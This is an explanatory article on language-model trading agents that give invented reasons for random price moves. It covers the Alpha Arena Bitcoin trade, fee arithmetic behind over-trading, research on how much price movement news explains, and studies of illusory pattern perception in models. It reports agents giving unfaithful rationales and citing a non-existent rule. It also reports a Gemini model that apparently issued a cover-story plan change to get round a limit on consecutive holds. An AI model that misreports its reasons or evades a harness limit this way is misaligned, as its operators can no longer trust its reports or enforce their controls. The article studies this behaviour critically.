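# Invented explanations for random price movements in language-model trading agents, and the risk of over-trading

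## What is an invented market explanation, and when does an agent trade too much?

A trading agent is a language model that repeatedly receives market and account data, writes out some reasoning, and issues buy and sell orders through software tools. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 such agents routinely held and moved real money in public markets. Developers usually ask the model for a rationale, the reason it states for a decision. Models nearly always supply one, even when the price movement is noise, meaning movement that carries no usable information about later prices. A rationale for noise must come from something other than the evidence. People may still believe it, and the agent may trade on it, paying fees each time for no benefit.

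### One Bitcoin purchase

In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a public contest called Alpha Arena. The models saw prices, volumes and a few technical indicators, but no news. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a post published during the contest, describes one trade in detail. At 10:10 Eastern time on 19 October, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per bitcoin with 20-times leverage, and gave its decision a confidence score of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

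The instrument was a perpetual future, a contract that follows the price of a coin and never expires. Regular "funding" payments keep the contract close to the coin's ordinary market price, according to the *Contract specifications* of Hyperliquid, the exchange where the contest took place. MetaMask's *Understanding leverage and liquidation* defines leverage as a multiplier on capital. The trader puts up a deposit, called the margin, and controls a larger position. *AI trades on Hyperliquid*, an outside record of the same trade in the newsletter Empire, puts the position at $66,978. At 20 times leverage, that position requires about $3,350 of margin, and a 1% move in Bitcoin changes the margin by 20%. If losses use up too much of the margin, the exchange forcibly closes the position, which is called liquidation.

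Claude's justification was that Bitcoin was "breaking above consolidation zone with strong momentum". It cited a moving average, the MACD (the gap between a faster and a slower moving average) and the RSI (a gauge from 0 to 100 that weighs recent gains against recent losses). Some of this matches the prompt, where the price was above its short-term average and the short-term MACD was positive.

The breakout is harder to find. The prompt listed ten recent Bitcoin prices, three minutes apart, and the last was $125 below the high of twelve minutes earlier. No consolidation zone appears in the Bitcoin data that Nof1 published. The justification also mentioned a "recovery from oversold" on the four-hour chart, but traders usually say "oversold" only when the RSI is below 30, and the lowest of the ten four-hour readings was 35.8. The four-hour MACD was rising but still well below zero, which Claude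 left out. The three favourable indicators were all calculated from the same past prices, so their agreement is closer to one observation than to three independent ones.

The trade made money anyway. Almost sixteen hours later, Bitcoin reached Claude's profit target of $111,000 and the position closed automatically. Empire recorded a profit of $1,807.

It is tempting to take that as confirmation of the breakout, and it is very weak confirmation. Claude had set the target $2,974 above its entry price of $108,026, and a stop-loss (an automatic exit at a loss) $1,665 below it. Suppose Bitcoin had followed a random walk without drift, a series whose next step nobody can predict from its past steps. The chance of touching the target before the stop is then the distance to the stop divided by the distance between the two exits:

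1,665 / (2,974 + 1,665) ≈ 0.36

So a buyer with no information would have made the same profit a little more than one time in three. Before fees, the losses the other times would have cancelled the gains.

More trades help distinguish skill from luck, but slowly. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls raw returns a noisy proxy for an agent's ability to select stocks. The blog analysis *Zero alpha* (2025) simulated random trading with leverage and frequency similar to those in the Alpha Arena contest, and about 10% of the runs did as well as the contest's best model had done by late October. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reported that four of the six models, including Claude Sonnet, finished with less money than they started with.

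Even if an agent trades with real skill, that does not show that its stated reasons are correct. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse. An explanation is coherent if its steps follow from one another, and grounded if the mechanism it names matches what observably happens. A model is competent if the actions it chooses improve the outcome. In experiments on compiler optimisation, where the model could observe little of what determined the result, language models often chose changes that worked but misidentified why they worked. These experiments did not involve trading, but an agent that sees a market only through ten prices and a handful of indicators surely cannot observe most of the causes either.

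### From data to order and back

The Bitcoin order came from a cycle that Nof1's software repeated every two or three minutes. The harness is everything around the model in such a system: the prompt, the data display, memory, tools, limits and order checks.

1. The harness collects data. In Alpha Arena this meant prices, volumes and indicators for six coins, together with the agent's cash, open positions and return so far.
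2. It places the data in a prompt, with standing instructions on fees, position sizes and output format. Nof1's prompt described its contents as "predictive signals so you can discover alpha", alpha being the trader's word for profit from skill. The wording took for granted that there was something to discover.
3. The model reasons in text. Claude first reviewed a position it already held in the coin XRP, then went through the other coins one by one and settled on Bitcoin.
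4. The model returns a structured order. Nof1 required the coin, direction, quantity and leverage, a profit target and stop-loss, a condition that would void the plan, a confidence score and a short justification.
5. The harness passes the order to the exchange, which fills it, meaning that it executes the trade at whatever price is available. Claude's fill came at $43.50 above the price in its prompt.
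6. The next call begins with fresh data. Claude held the Bitcoin position through 443 consecutive calls. In the last of these, the justification field for Bitcoin is empty.

Alpha Arena gave its models no history of their earlier reasoning, so in later calls Claude could not see most of what it had written at 10:10. Each later prompt did include the exit plan as part of the account data, and Claude checked the position against it.

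*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day deployment in which users funded thousands of agents with real cryptocurrency. Each call had to end in exactly one action: buy, sell or observe. The prompt included recent memory, so earlier statements could return as input. Before money moved, software rejected any order with an invalid token, an insufficient balance or an impossible size. Such checks establish that an order is well formed and affordable, but they don't test the reason for it, so an order with an invented reason can pass.

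### Four failures under one name

"Hallucination" is the everyday word for almost any confident falsehood from a language model. In trading it covers at least four failures.

- A false fact misstates something that the agent could have checked. In the same October reasoning, Claude placed Ether above its "20-day moving average", while the 20-period averages in Nof1's prompt format ran over three-minute and four-hour intervals, which come to one hour and a little over three days.
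- A false cause attaches the wrong explanation to a movement that did happen. The price of DOGPANTS, a token in DX Terminal Pro, crashed while the game's rules were eliminating it and compensating its holders, and agents took the crash as proof that their reason for owning it had failed.
- A made-up rule is an instruction that nobody gave. In tests before that deployment, agents justified sales by citing "Hierarchy rule #2", which did not exist.
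- An unfaithful rationale is a stated reason that did not produce the decision. Barton and colleagues mention a test that rotated the names of tokens across market data: models favoured tokens with animal names, and their explanations cited the market data.

These problems need different checks. Anyone with the prompt can catch a false fact or a made-up rule by comparing the explanation with the prompt. A false cause is harder to catch, because the checker has to know what moved the price, or at least that nothing in the data could have revealed it. To catch an unfaithful rationale, the checker has to run the agent again with something changed and see whether the decision depends on the stated reason or on a factor the rationale left out.

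These failures can also occur separately. An agent that buys because it mistakenly sees a breakout, and says so, has reported its reason faithfully even though the breakout does not exist. Another agent might describe the market accurately but have bought because of the token's name. False facts, false causes and made-up rules are invented explanations in the plainest sense, because the available evidence does not support what the agent states. An unfaithful rationale may be accurate about the market but wrong about why the agent traded.

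### Confabulation

Neuropsychologists use an older and more exact word, confabulation, for part of this. Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia. According to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, Bonhoeffer in 1901 distinguished spontaneous, dream-like stories from a "confabulation of embarrassment", which fills a gap in memory. Later writers noticed that questioning could provoke the gap-filling kind.

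*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with memory impairments after frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but when someone asks how long he has been married, he says four months instead of thirty years. Asked how he can already have four children, he says they were adopted. The adoption story serves only to make the four-month marriage plausible, and Henry believes both.

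Most such stories are plausible. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* explains that they draw on habits, repeated events and over-learned information, and that a listener who does not know the patient's life cannot tell them from true memories. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed MG's own problems and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* notes that patients can also act on what they have made up, feeling strongly that they are right.

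Healthy people do something similar when they explain their choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop to pick the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewer asked directly. (The researchers had been trying to manipulate the smell of the garments, without success, and came on the position effect by accident.)

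They proposed that people explain a choice by applying a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking up a record of how they decided. One piece of evidence is that people who only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this account, a report can still be correct if the true cause happens to be a plausible one.

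Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers in their study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that other reasons may have mattered more to a given person than position did. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the study is mistaken because it tests introspection against the causes of a decision process instead of the process itself.

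Bortolotti describes three ways a shopper could arrive at the answer "it was the brightest". One shopper really sees the right-most pair as brighter and chooses it for that reason, so the explanation is accurate even though the belief behind it is false. Another chooses by position without knowing it, and confabulates. A third takes the question as a request for a good reason to choose the pair, and gives one without trying to describe how they chose. The third case matters for trading because the field Claude had to fill in was called "justification". A model that fills it with reasons that would justify a purchase has arguably done what the form required.

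The word "confabulation" carries over to language models because their situation is much the same. A model has to answer a question without the information that would settle it, and it can draw on a large store of plausible answers, in this case from everything people have written about markets. Whether it shares Henry's sincerity and feeling of being right is a separate question, and the comparison does not depend on it. The comparison does require the absence of deceit, which can't always be assumed. In a test described by Nof1, an explanation from Gemini 2.5 Flash looks more like a cover story than a confabulation. The model was limited to three consecutive "hold" actions, and its internal reasoning included complaints about the limit. It then issued a change of plan, with a bland one-line explanation in the visible field, and went back to holding.

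Bortolotti would define confabulation by its lack of evidence, because a person without evidence can still be right by accident. "Invented explanation" has this wider meaning, which covers both true and false accounts. "Confabulation" is most useful as a narrower term for a plausible but false account given without intent to deceive.

### Over-trading and over-sizing

Whether an agent trades too much depends on what its trades cost and what they can be expected to earn. Traders measure both in basis points, or hundredths of one percent. Hyperliquid's *Fees* lists a base rate of 0.045% of the position, or 4.5 basis points, for an order that executes immediately. A trader pays this fee twice in a round trip, once to open the position and once to close it, for a total of 9 basis points. On the Bitcoin trade, that is about $61, close to the $59 gap between the rise in the position's value and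 the profit that Empire recorded. The exchange charges the fee on the whole position, so at 20-times leverage a round trip costs 1.8% of the trader's margin.

An edge is an expected gain per trade, before costs, that is greater than zero. If *e* is the edge and *c* the cost of a round trip, both as fractions of the position, then *n* round trips of size *S* have an expected result of

*n* × *S* × (*e* − *c*)

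When *e* is larger than *c*, more trades mean more expected profit. When it is smaller, each trade lowers expected profit, and an agent with no edge has an expected loss proportional to the volume it trades. Over-trading is trading more often, or in larger total volume, than the edge can cover. A high trade count therefore doesn't prove over-trading. An agent with an edge of 12 basis points and costs of 9 can trade often without over-trading, while an agent with no edge over-trades even if it places only one order. An agent can also be profitable overall and still over-trade if it adds weak trades to a few good ones.

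Trading costs matter most when price movements are small. If an agent's wins and losses before costs are all of size *g*, and a round trip costs *c*, the agent has to be right with probability ½ + *c*/(2*g*) to break even. On Hyperliquid, with movements of 1%, that is 54.5% of the time. The ten prices in Claude's prompt moved by about 7 basis points per three-minute step on average, which is less than the cost of a round trip, so an agent that traded single steps of that size would lose money even if it were right every time. In DX Terminal Pro, each swap cost 2.3%, or 4.6% for a round trip, so an agent that aimed for movements of 10% had to be right about 73% of the time.

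If Claude had closed and reopened the Bitcoin position twenty times during those 443 calls instead of holding it, the extra fees would have been roughly $1,200, or two-thirds of the profit.

Over-sizing is a separate fault that means risking too much on a single trade, even if the agent trades rarely. It can ruin a trader who has an edge and pays very little in fees. The Bitcoin position was about six and a half times the value of Claude's whole account, and by Claude's own figure a stop-loss exit would have cost $997, nearly a tenth of the account. Losing a tenth of the remaining balance five times in a row would shrink an account by about 40%. On the random-walk assumption, five losses in a row would happen about once in nine attempts.

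Trading too often and taking positions that are too large are separate faults, and correcting one can worsen the other. In both systems that Barton and colleagues studied, users set trading activity, trade size and risk tolerance on separate sliders. When early versions of Nof1's agents over-traded, the company rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger positions, introduced leverage, and tied position size to the model's stated confidence.

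An agent can commit either fault without inventing an explanation, and an invented explanation does not always lead to one. One agent can hold a position for a week because of a nonsensical story and pay no further trading fees, while another buys and sells every few minutes and describes the market correctly each time. If the harness ties position size to confidence, as Nof1's did, a confident invented explanation can enlarge a position without adding trades.

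## How much of a price movement has a cause that anyone can name?

Claude's reason for buying Bitcoin was a breakout that does not appear in the price data Nof1 published. Calling such a reason invented implies some standard for a good one, and that standard depends on how often price movements have an identifiable cause. Economists have studied this for stocks since the 1980s, and their estimates range from less than 1% of price variation to about half, depending on what they count as a cause and when they look.

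### Unpredictable does not mean uncaused

The simplest model of a price is the random walk. With *p*ₜ for the logarithm of the price at time *t*, it has the form

*p*ₜ₊₁ = *p*ₜ + *μ* + *ε*ₜ₊₁, where E[*ε*ₜ₊₁ | all earlier prices] = 0

Here *μ* is the average drift, which is tiny over minutes or days, and *ε* is the surprise. The second part of the formula means that surprises average zero whatever came before, so a chart of past prices gives a trader no expected profit. (It can still help with the size of the next move, because turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days.)

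The surprises may have good causes. Suppose a drug company's shares will be worth $120 if the regulator approves a new drug and $80 if it doesn't, and traders put the chance of approval at 75%. The shares should then trade at $110. Approval raises the price by $10 and rejection lowers it by $30, so the expected change is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. Traders can't expect to profit by trading before the decision, even though the cause of the price change will be obvious afterwards. When a market absorbs news quickly and completely, its prices look more like a random walk, because news that is already known doesn't help forecast the next change.

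A true explanation can therefore be useless for trading. Someone who buys at $120 because the regulator approved the drug is right about the cause but has no edge. Black (1986), in *Noise*, distinguished between trading on information, which people can rightly expect to be profitable, and trading on noise "as if it were information". He put people who trade on news that the price already reflects in the same position as those who trade on noise. He also argued that traders often cannot tell whether they are trading on information or noise, because returns are such an unreliable measure of skill.

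Black thought that a stock's price and its underlying value both follow something like a random walk, with the price drifting back towards value, often too gradually for anyone to notice. He proposed calling a market efficient if the price is between half and twice the value, and guessed that almost all markets meet this test at least 90% of the time. He called the factor of two arbitrary. But if he was roughly right, a price can move a long way without any event causing it before anyone could show that the price was wrong.

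### What economists could trace to news

Roll (1988), in *R^2*, measured how much of the price movement in large stocks he could account for in hindsight. He used economy-wide influences, the returns of other stocks in the same industry, and public news about the company. On average, these factors accounted for about 35% of the variance in monthly returns and 20% in daily returns.

Roll also removed all dates around reports in the financial press. If company news caused most of the unexplained movement, the market and the industry should have accounted for a much larger share of the movement on the remaining days. Removing the news days changed how often extreme returns occurred, but the share barely rose, so news could not account for most of the unexplained movement. Roll suggested that some of it might come from traders acting on private information.

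*What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1988) first measured how much of the movement in the whole stock market could be explained by economic news. It took seven monthly series, including dividends, industrial production, interest rates and inflation, predicted each from past values, and treated the prediction errors as news. From 1926 to 1985, this news explained about a fifth of the variance in monthly stock returns. A looser method, which also included the next two months of data in case the market had anticipated them, raised the figure to at most 39%. That figure is probably too high, because a falling stock market can itself cause a drop in production.

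They then looked at 49 political, military and policy events between 1941 and 1987, chosen because the New York Times had made them its lead story and had reported an effect on the stock market. The S&P index moved up or down by an average of 1.46% on those days, against 0.56% on all days. The news mattered, but even these moves were too small for such events to explain the volatility of ordinary days.

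Finally, they listed the fifty largest daily moves since 1946 beside the newspaper's explanations. Some had an obvious cause, such as President Eisenhower's heart attack, but for most, the cited news was not especially important. After the fourth-largest move, a fall of 6.73% on 3 September 1946, the newspaper reported "no basic reason for the assault on prices". Cutler and colleagues granted that nobody can refute the idea that traders respond to news researchers miss, but they doubted it because news that big should leave traces in the press or in official statistics. According to CBS News' *What moves stock prices?*, the economist Bradford Cornell later repeated the exercise with data that included the 2008 crash and found large moves just as mysterious.

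### When machines read the news

Researchers in the 1980s may have been bad at recognising relevant news. *Which News Moves Stock Prices?* (Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) used software to sort 1.9 million newswire stories about S&P 500 companies into events such as acquisitions, lawsuits and analyst recommendations. Only half of the stories contained such an event. Days with only the other stories looked much like days without news, but stock prices were more than twice as volatile on days with an identified event. The overall market explained 33% of the variance in a stock's returns on days without news and 16% on days with identified news. Roll had looked for this difference and missed it.

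Boudoukh, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Information, trading, and volatility*, extended this work to US data from 2000 to 2015 and found that relevant news accounted for 49.6% of company-specific volatility overnight but only 12.4% during trading hours. The second figure matters more for an agent that trades throughout the day. Prices also move far more while the exchange is open than while it is closed. French and Roll (1986), in *Stock Return Variances*, considered three explanations for this pattern: more public news in business hours, private information that enters prices through trading, and pricing errors.

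Brogaard, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *What moves stock prices?*, estimated how much of the movement in stock prices comes from information and how much is noise, without using any news. They followed each shock to a stock's price until the price settled, then counted the lasting part of the change as information and the rest as noise. For US stocks from 1960 to 2015, noise made up 31% of daily variance, public information about the company 37%, private information 24%, and market-wide information 8%. They estimated that noise makes up 82% of variance within the day, but they extrapolated that figure from older work on 1989 data.

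The "public information" share is the lasting part of price changes left after accounting for the market and unusual buying and selling. Nobody matched it to actual announcements, so the 69% does not show how many movements have a cause someone could name. Private information is, almost by definition, unavailable to an agent that sees prices and indicators. "Noise" has a narrower meaning here than in the random-walk model, because anyone who recognises a temporary movement in time can in principle predict that it will fade.

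Estimates are much lower when the text of the news has to account for the direction and size of a movement. *Accounting for News* (Wang, Rachev and Fabozzi, 2026) used a language model to read 466,000 reports of important events that US companies filed with the securities regulator. The text accounted for 5.5% of the variance in returns on the first day the market could react. Price movements after earnings announcements are easier to explain. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing* (Koijen and Levy, 2026) had AI models learn readable rules for how prices react to these announcements. According to Chicago Booth's *How AI Is Helping to Explain Stock-Price Moves*, the best models explained about 17% of same-day moves in a live test on nearly 2,000 announcements, while the standard measure, the gap between reported and forecast earnings, explains about 5%.

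Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) report the lowest figures in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*. They fixed their analysis in advance and tested it on S&P 500 stocks from January to July 2026. They removed market and sector effects, hid the companies' names, and counted quiet days as well as days with news. A model's reading of all the day's news explained between 0.25% and 0.82% of the remaining price movement. The commercial models could often guess the hidden company and might have seen text from the test period in training, but both should have raised the figures.

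Much of the gap between 49.6% and 0.82% is probably due to the two numbers measuring different things. Anyone who hears that a court has ruled on a company's main patent can expect a large price move without knowing its direction or exact size. It is therefore much safer to say that there was news than to say that the news was worth a 3% rise.

All of these studies are about stocks, mostly over days or longer. Alpha Arena's models traded cryptocurrencies, which publish no earnings, and they received prices at three-minute intervals but no news. The share of those price movements whose cause they could have identified was surely close to zero.

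### Twenty coin flips

Charts still seem to offer plenty to explain. Suppose that a price goes up or down at each step according to a fair coin, and that somebody watches it for twenty steps. Five equal results in a row would look like a trend. To find how often this happens, compare each flip with the one before it. Twenty flips give 19 comparisons, and a run of five appears wherever four comparisons in a row come out "same". Of the 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible patterns of comparisons, 283,953 contain no such stretch. The chance of at least one run of five or more is therefore

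1 − 283,953 / 524,288 ≈ 0.46

With six independent series, the chance that none has a run is 0.542⁶ ≈ 0.025. At least one has a run about 97% of the time, and on average nearly three do. Someone watching six assets will nearly always see a "trend" to explain, even though the flip after a run is still fifty-fifty.

The models in Alpha Arena also followed six coins, but through shorter windows. A window of ten prices, as in the Bitcoin part of the prompt, contains nine changes. The chance of five changes in a row in the same direction is 19% for one coin and 71% for at least one of six. The harness supplied a new window every few minutes. Anyone who also counts breakouts, rebounds and crossing averages as patterns will find one even more often.

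Real assets are not independent, and cryptocurrencies in particular tend to rise and fall together. If all six coins moved as one, the chance of seeing a run in twenty steps would drop back to 46%. If they moved in three independent pairs, with the two coins in each pair moving together, it would be 84%. Correlation makes false trends rarer but more convincing, because a run in one coin tends to come with runs in the others. Six rising charts may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence for a market-wide cause than to six.

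This gives an agent something to explain, but doesn't show that it will trade on its explanation. A placebo test, which runs an agent on series like these, can measure both whether it offers explanations and whether it trades on them.

### Reasons written after the close

Human commentators have to explain the same charts by a deadline. On Cutler and colleagues' list, the newspaper attributed one fall partly to "profit taking" and one rise partly to "bargain hunting". The first phrase could explain any fall that follows a rise, and the second any rise that follows a fall. The newspaper explained a rise in June 1962 mainly by the long fall before it, after which "a rally was due". The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term "narrative fallacy" for the general habit of turning a sequence of facts into a story with causes, and then finding the sequence less random than it was. Black noticed that trained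 economists also tend to assume that the earlier of two events caused the later one. Language models learn from decades of such commentary, which offers a reason for the price movements of almost every trading day.

Dehkordi and colleagues showed one of the commercial models the day's news together with the price movement, and asked to what extent the news explained the movement. Adding these answers raised the share of explained variance from 0.82% to 15.8%, and on days with news it reached 37.5%. But the model had already seen the price movement, so its answers were bound to fit better.

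Later returns can be used to check whether the extra 15 points reflect real causes. Boudoukh and colleagues found in their earlier study that extreme moves on days with identified news tended to continue slightly, while extreme moves without news tended to reverse. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Later returns added about a tenth to the part of a movement that the filings accounted for, and partly reversed movements on days without news. If the model's after-the-fact explanations had identified real causes, the movements it explained should have lasted better than the others, but if anything they reversed slightly more.

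### What would support an explanation

For most short price movements, the supported answer is that nobody knows the cause. A cause may still exist, and an agent that names one may be right by luck, but plausibility alone doesn't make its explanation supported.

The cause has to come before the movement, but not so long before that the price already reflects it. In Dehkordi and colleagues' test, the commercial models' readings of news from before the opening bell had a small correlation, about 0.075, with the overnight price change and almost none with the change after the opening. An agent that attributes an 11 a.m. rise to a 7 a.m. announcement therefore has little evidence for its explanation. Time stamps can also mislead. The researchers had to discard articles that explained a stock's movement but were time-stamped before it happened.

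The cause also has to imply a direction, and someone has to be able to say which before seeing the price. An explanation that would fit a rise and a fall equally well explains neither. Strong employment figures, for example, can raise share prices when investors worry about growth and lower them when investors worry about interest rates. The direction is hard to predict even from the news itself. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw the next day's Wall Street Journal front page and bet on the S&P 500. They were right 51.5% of the time. About 45% of them lost money, and 16% went bust.

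When commentators explain a price movement, the check they most often skip is comparing it with movements after similar news. Cutler and colleagues' list includes eleven presidential elections, and after six of them the S&P index moved less than on an average day. An election alone therefore does not explain why the index fell 4.61% after Truman's victory in 1948. The explanation has to include what set that election apart, such as the surprise. The comparison should also cover similar movements without such news, which the coin flips suggest will be common.

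Last, the explanation should lead to a forecast that can fail. Koijen and Levy's live test met this condition because the models could not have known the outcomes in advance. Claude's Bitcoin order partly met it by setting a profit target and a stop-loss. One trade is little evidence, but a few hundred with the same stated reason would begin to show whether prices rise more often than expected by chance after Claude reports a breakout.

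## Do language models see causes in data that contain none, and why?

A short price chart, even one generated by coin flips, nearly always contains a run or a rebound that looks like a trend. Illusory pattern perception is the psychological term for seeing a meaningful relation in data that are random or too sparse to show one. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models for it on three tasks and gave each task to about 100 people for comparison.

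They define the error as a difference:

illusory pattern perception = strength of the relation that a subject perceives − strength that the evidence supports

Nobody can measure the perceived strength directly, so the researchers infer it from choices and ratings. They also have to make debatable assumptions about what a neutral answer would be.

### Thirty-six statements about two companies

In the investment task, the model plays a stock-market investor and reads 36 statements, in random order, about "Company A" and "Company B". These aren't real company names, so beliefs about particular stocks can't affect the choice. One company gets 24 statements, 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable. The other gets 12, 8 favourable and 4 unfavourable, so two-thirds of the news is good for both. The model then picks one stock to buy. Mai and colleagues call the company with more statements the larger one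 and treat an even split of choices as neutral. On average, models chose the smaller company 31% of the time and people chose it 40%.

In a similar task, models and people read 26 statements about one group of animals and 13 about another, then chose a teammate from one of the groups. The gap was much wider here, with models choosing from the smaller group 15% of the time and people 46%.

The remaining task is closer to explaining a price movement, because it involves judging a possible cause. In one scenario, the reader is up for promotion and notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker. The next day, the boss refuses the promotion. In the other, the families of three construction companies' owners have all stayed at the same bed and breakfast. The companies then raise their prices, and the reader, who owns shares in one of them, makes a lot of money. Models and people rated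 how far the events may be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain". The average rating was 5.37 for models and 4.34 for people.

These averages hide large differences between models:

| | Chose the smaller company | Chose the smaller animal group | Rating of ambiguous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 46% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 4% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 5% | 5.89 |
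| GPT-5 | 9% | 13% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 12% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 48% | 17% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 37% | 28% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66% | 11% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 30% | 32% | 4.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23% | 17% | 6.46 |

It's hard to see one general weakness in this table. GPT-3.5 had the most lopsided choices but rated the ambiguous events almost as people did, and Gemma preferred the smaller company. The 9-percentage-point difference between models and people on the investment task is less than two standard errors, so it may be chance, but the differences on the other two tasks are far too large to be chance.

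The newest model in the study, GPT-5.2, was released in December 2025, so the results don't cover 2026 models. GPT-5.2's 43% on the investment task is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the larger company?

Suppose that each company has some true long-run share of favourable reports, and that the investor starts with no idea what it is, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *f* favourable reports out of *n*, the best estimate of that share is (*f* + 1) / (*n* + 2). This gives

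larger company: 17 / 26 ≈ 0.654
smaller company: 9 / 14 ≈ 0.643

The larger company is slightly more likely to be the better one, with a probability of about 52%. Because the task forces a choice, someone who always takes the option more likely to be better will pick the larger company every time, even with so small an advantage. On this view, GPT-3.5 behaved sensibly in picking the larger company 94% of the time. An investor who dislikes uncertainty has a further reason to prefer the company with twice as much information. An even split is therefore not the only rational answer, and the main result alone doesn't establish an illusion.

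Mai and colleagues ran three variants with four of the models. In one, both companies had 12 statements. GPT-4o chose the company that originally had half as many statements as its rival 43% of the time, up from 21% in the original version. Llama and Qwen also chose it more often, by about 16 percentage points each, so the number of statements did influence these three models. GPT-5.2 chose it 43% of the time in both versions, so there is no sign that the number affected its choice.

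In another variant, the larger company was worse, with 14 favourable statements out of 22, against 8 out of 12 for the smaller one. An investor who started with no view of either company would now estimate 0.625 for the larger and 0.643 for the smaller, so the argument above favours the smaller company. GPT-4o still chose the smaller company only 35% of the time, Qwen 40% and GPT-5.2 41%, while Llama chose it 57% of the time. The argument therefore doesn't justify the first three results.

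But the variant only partly answers the objection, because an investor may reasonably start with some belief about how good companies are. Suppose that belief is worth eight imaginary statements, four good and four bad. The two companies' estimates are then equal, at (14 + 4) / (22 + 8) = 0.60 and (8 + 4) / (12 + 8) = 0.60. An investor who believes more firmly that companies are mostly average should choose the one with more statements. A larger difference in quality between the companies would have made a better control.

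The last variant had such a difference, with nearly equal numbers of statements. One company had 7 favourable statements out of 13, and the other had 8 out of 12. GPT-5.2 and Qwen usually chose the better company. GPT-4o chose the worse one 44% of the time and Llama 54%, neither clearly different from chance. Part of the problem may be that these two models are bad at comparing proportions.

None of this measures over-trading. The task had no trading costs, and the model had to buy one of the two stocks.

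### Hints and proof

The neutral point of the ambiguous-events task is also debatable. If three competitors meet and then all raise their prices, many sensible people would suspect a deal and could fairly rate one as 5 ("somewhat likely").

The controls are more convincing here. Mai and colleagues wrote one version with evidence against a connection, in which the boss decided on the promotion before the emails increased, and another with direct evidence for it, such as records showing that the coworker influenced the promotion committee. GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 2.55 with evidence against, 6.24 for the ambiguous version and 6.98 with direct evidence. Its average for the ambiguous version, where the events merely coincided in time, was therefore 83% of the way from the lowest figure to the highest. Qwen's average for that version was a little under halfway.

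All four models in this test responded correctly to evidence against a connection, so they weren't simply treating everything as linked. But GPT-5.2 hardly distinguished a hint of a connection from documented proof. Its average was almost the same, 6.17, when the researchers extended the test to ten scenarios on subjects such as scholarships, insurance claims and restaurant inspections.

I would expect this to matter more for a trading agent than the choice between two companies.

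A headline followed a few minutes later by a price movement has the same form as the emails followed by the refusal, and the agent usually has no records to consult.

### What weakened the effect

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt narrowed the gap between models and people from 31 to 20 percentage points in the animal task and from 9 to 6 in the investment task. It also lowered ratings of ambiguous events from about 24% above the human average to 11% above it.

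Mai and colleagues also tried explicit reminders on three small open models. For the two choice tasks, they told the models to label each statement, calculate the proportion of positive ones for each side and ignore the totals. DeepSeek's rate of choosing the smaller company rose from 37% to 52%, and Gemma's fell from 66% to 60%. For the ambiguous events, they asked the models to give alternative explanations and evidence on both sides, and to admit uncertainty. Average ratings fell from 5.94 to 4.90 for Llama, from 5.12 to 3.80 for Gemma and from 4.14 to 3.44 for DeepSeek.

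The lower ratings after the reminder may not reflect better judgement. DeepSeek went from close to "uncertain" to leaning against a connection, although the scenarios contained no evidence against one. The researchers report the reminder's effect only for ambiguous scenarios. If it also lowered ratings where there was direct evidence, it would have made the models more cautious without making them better at telling hints from proof.

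Their last method changed the models' internal activity. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, some of which people can label, such as "negative performance signals". The researchers picked the ten features that the reminder changed most, then added those changes to the model's activity while it answered without the reminder. Llama's average rating fell from 5.94 to 4.48, and all three models moved closer to an even split between the animal groups. On the investment task, DeepSeek and Gemma moved closer to an even split, while Llama had been near one from the start.

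Ten randomly chosen features also lowered Llama's rating, to 5.31, so more than 40% of the effect didn't depend on which features were chosen. A stronger intervention lowered the rating to 4.06 but made 32 of 100 answers unusable.

### A medicine that does nothing

Psychologists have an older test with a clearer right answer. They show people a list of patients, some of whom took a medicine and some of whom recovered, and ask how well the medicine works. The usual measure of the relation is

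Δ*P* = P(recovery | medicine) − P(recovery | no medicine)

If 40 of 100 treated patients recover and 40 of 100 untreated patients also recover, Δ*P* is zero. Psychologists call this a null contingency, and people often see an effect anyway.

For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 such lists, each with 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models from 2024 to rate the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") to 100, with 50 meaning "quite effective". The average ratings were 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave the correct answer of zero about a fifth of the time, Claude less than 5%, and GPT-4o mini never.

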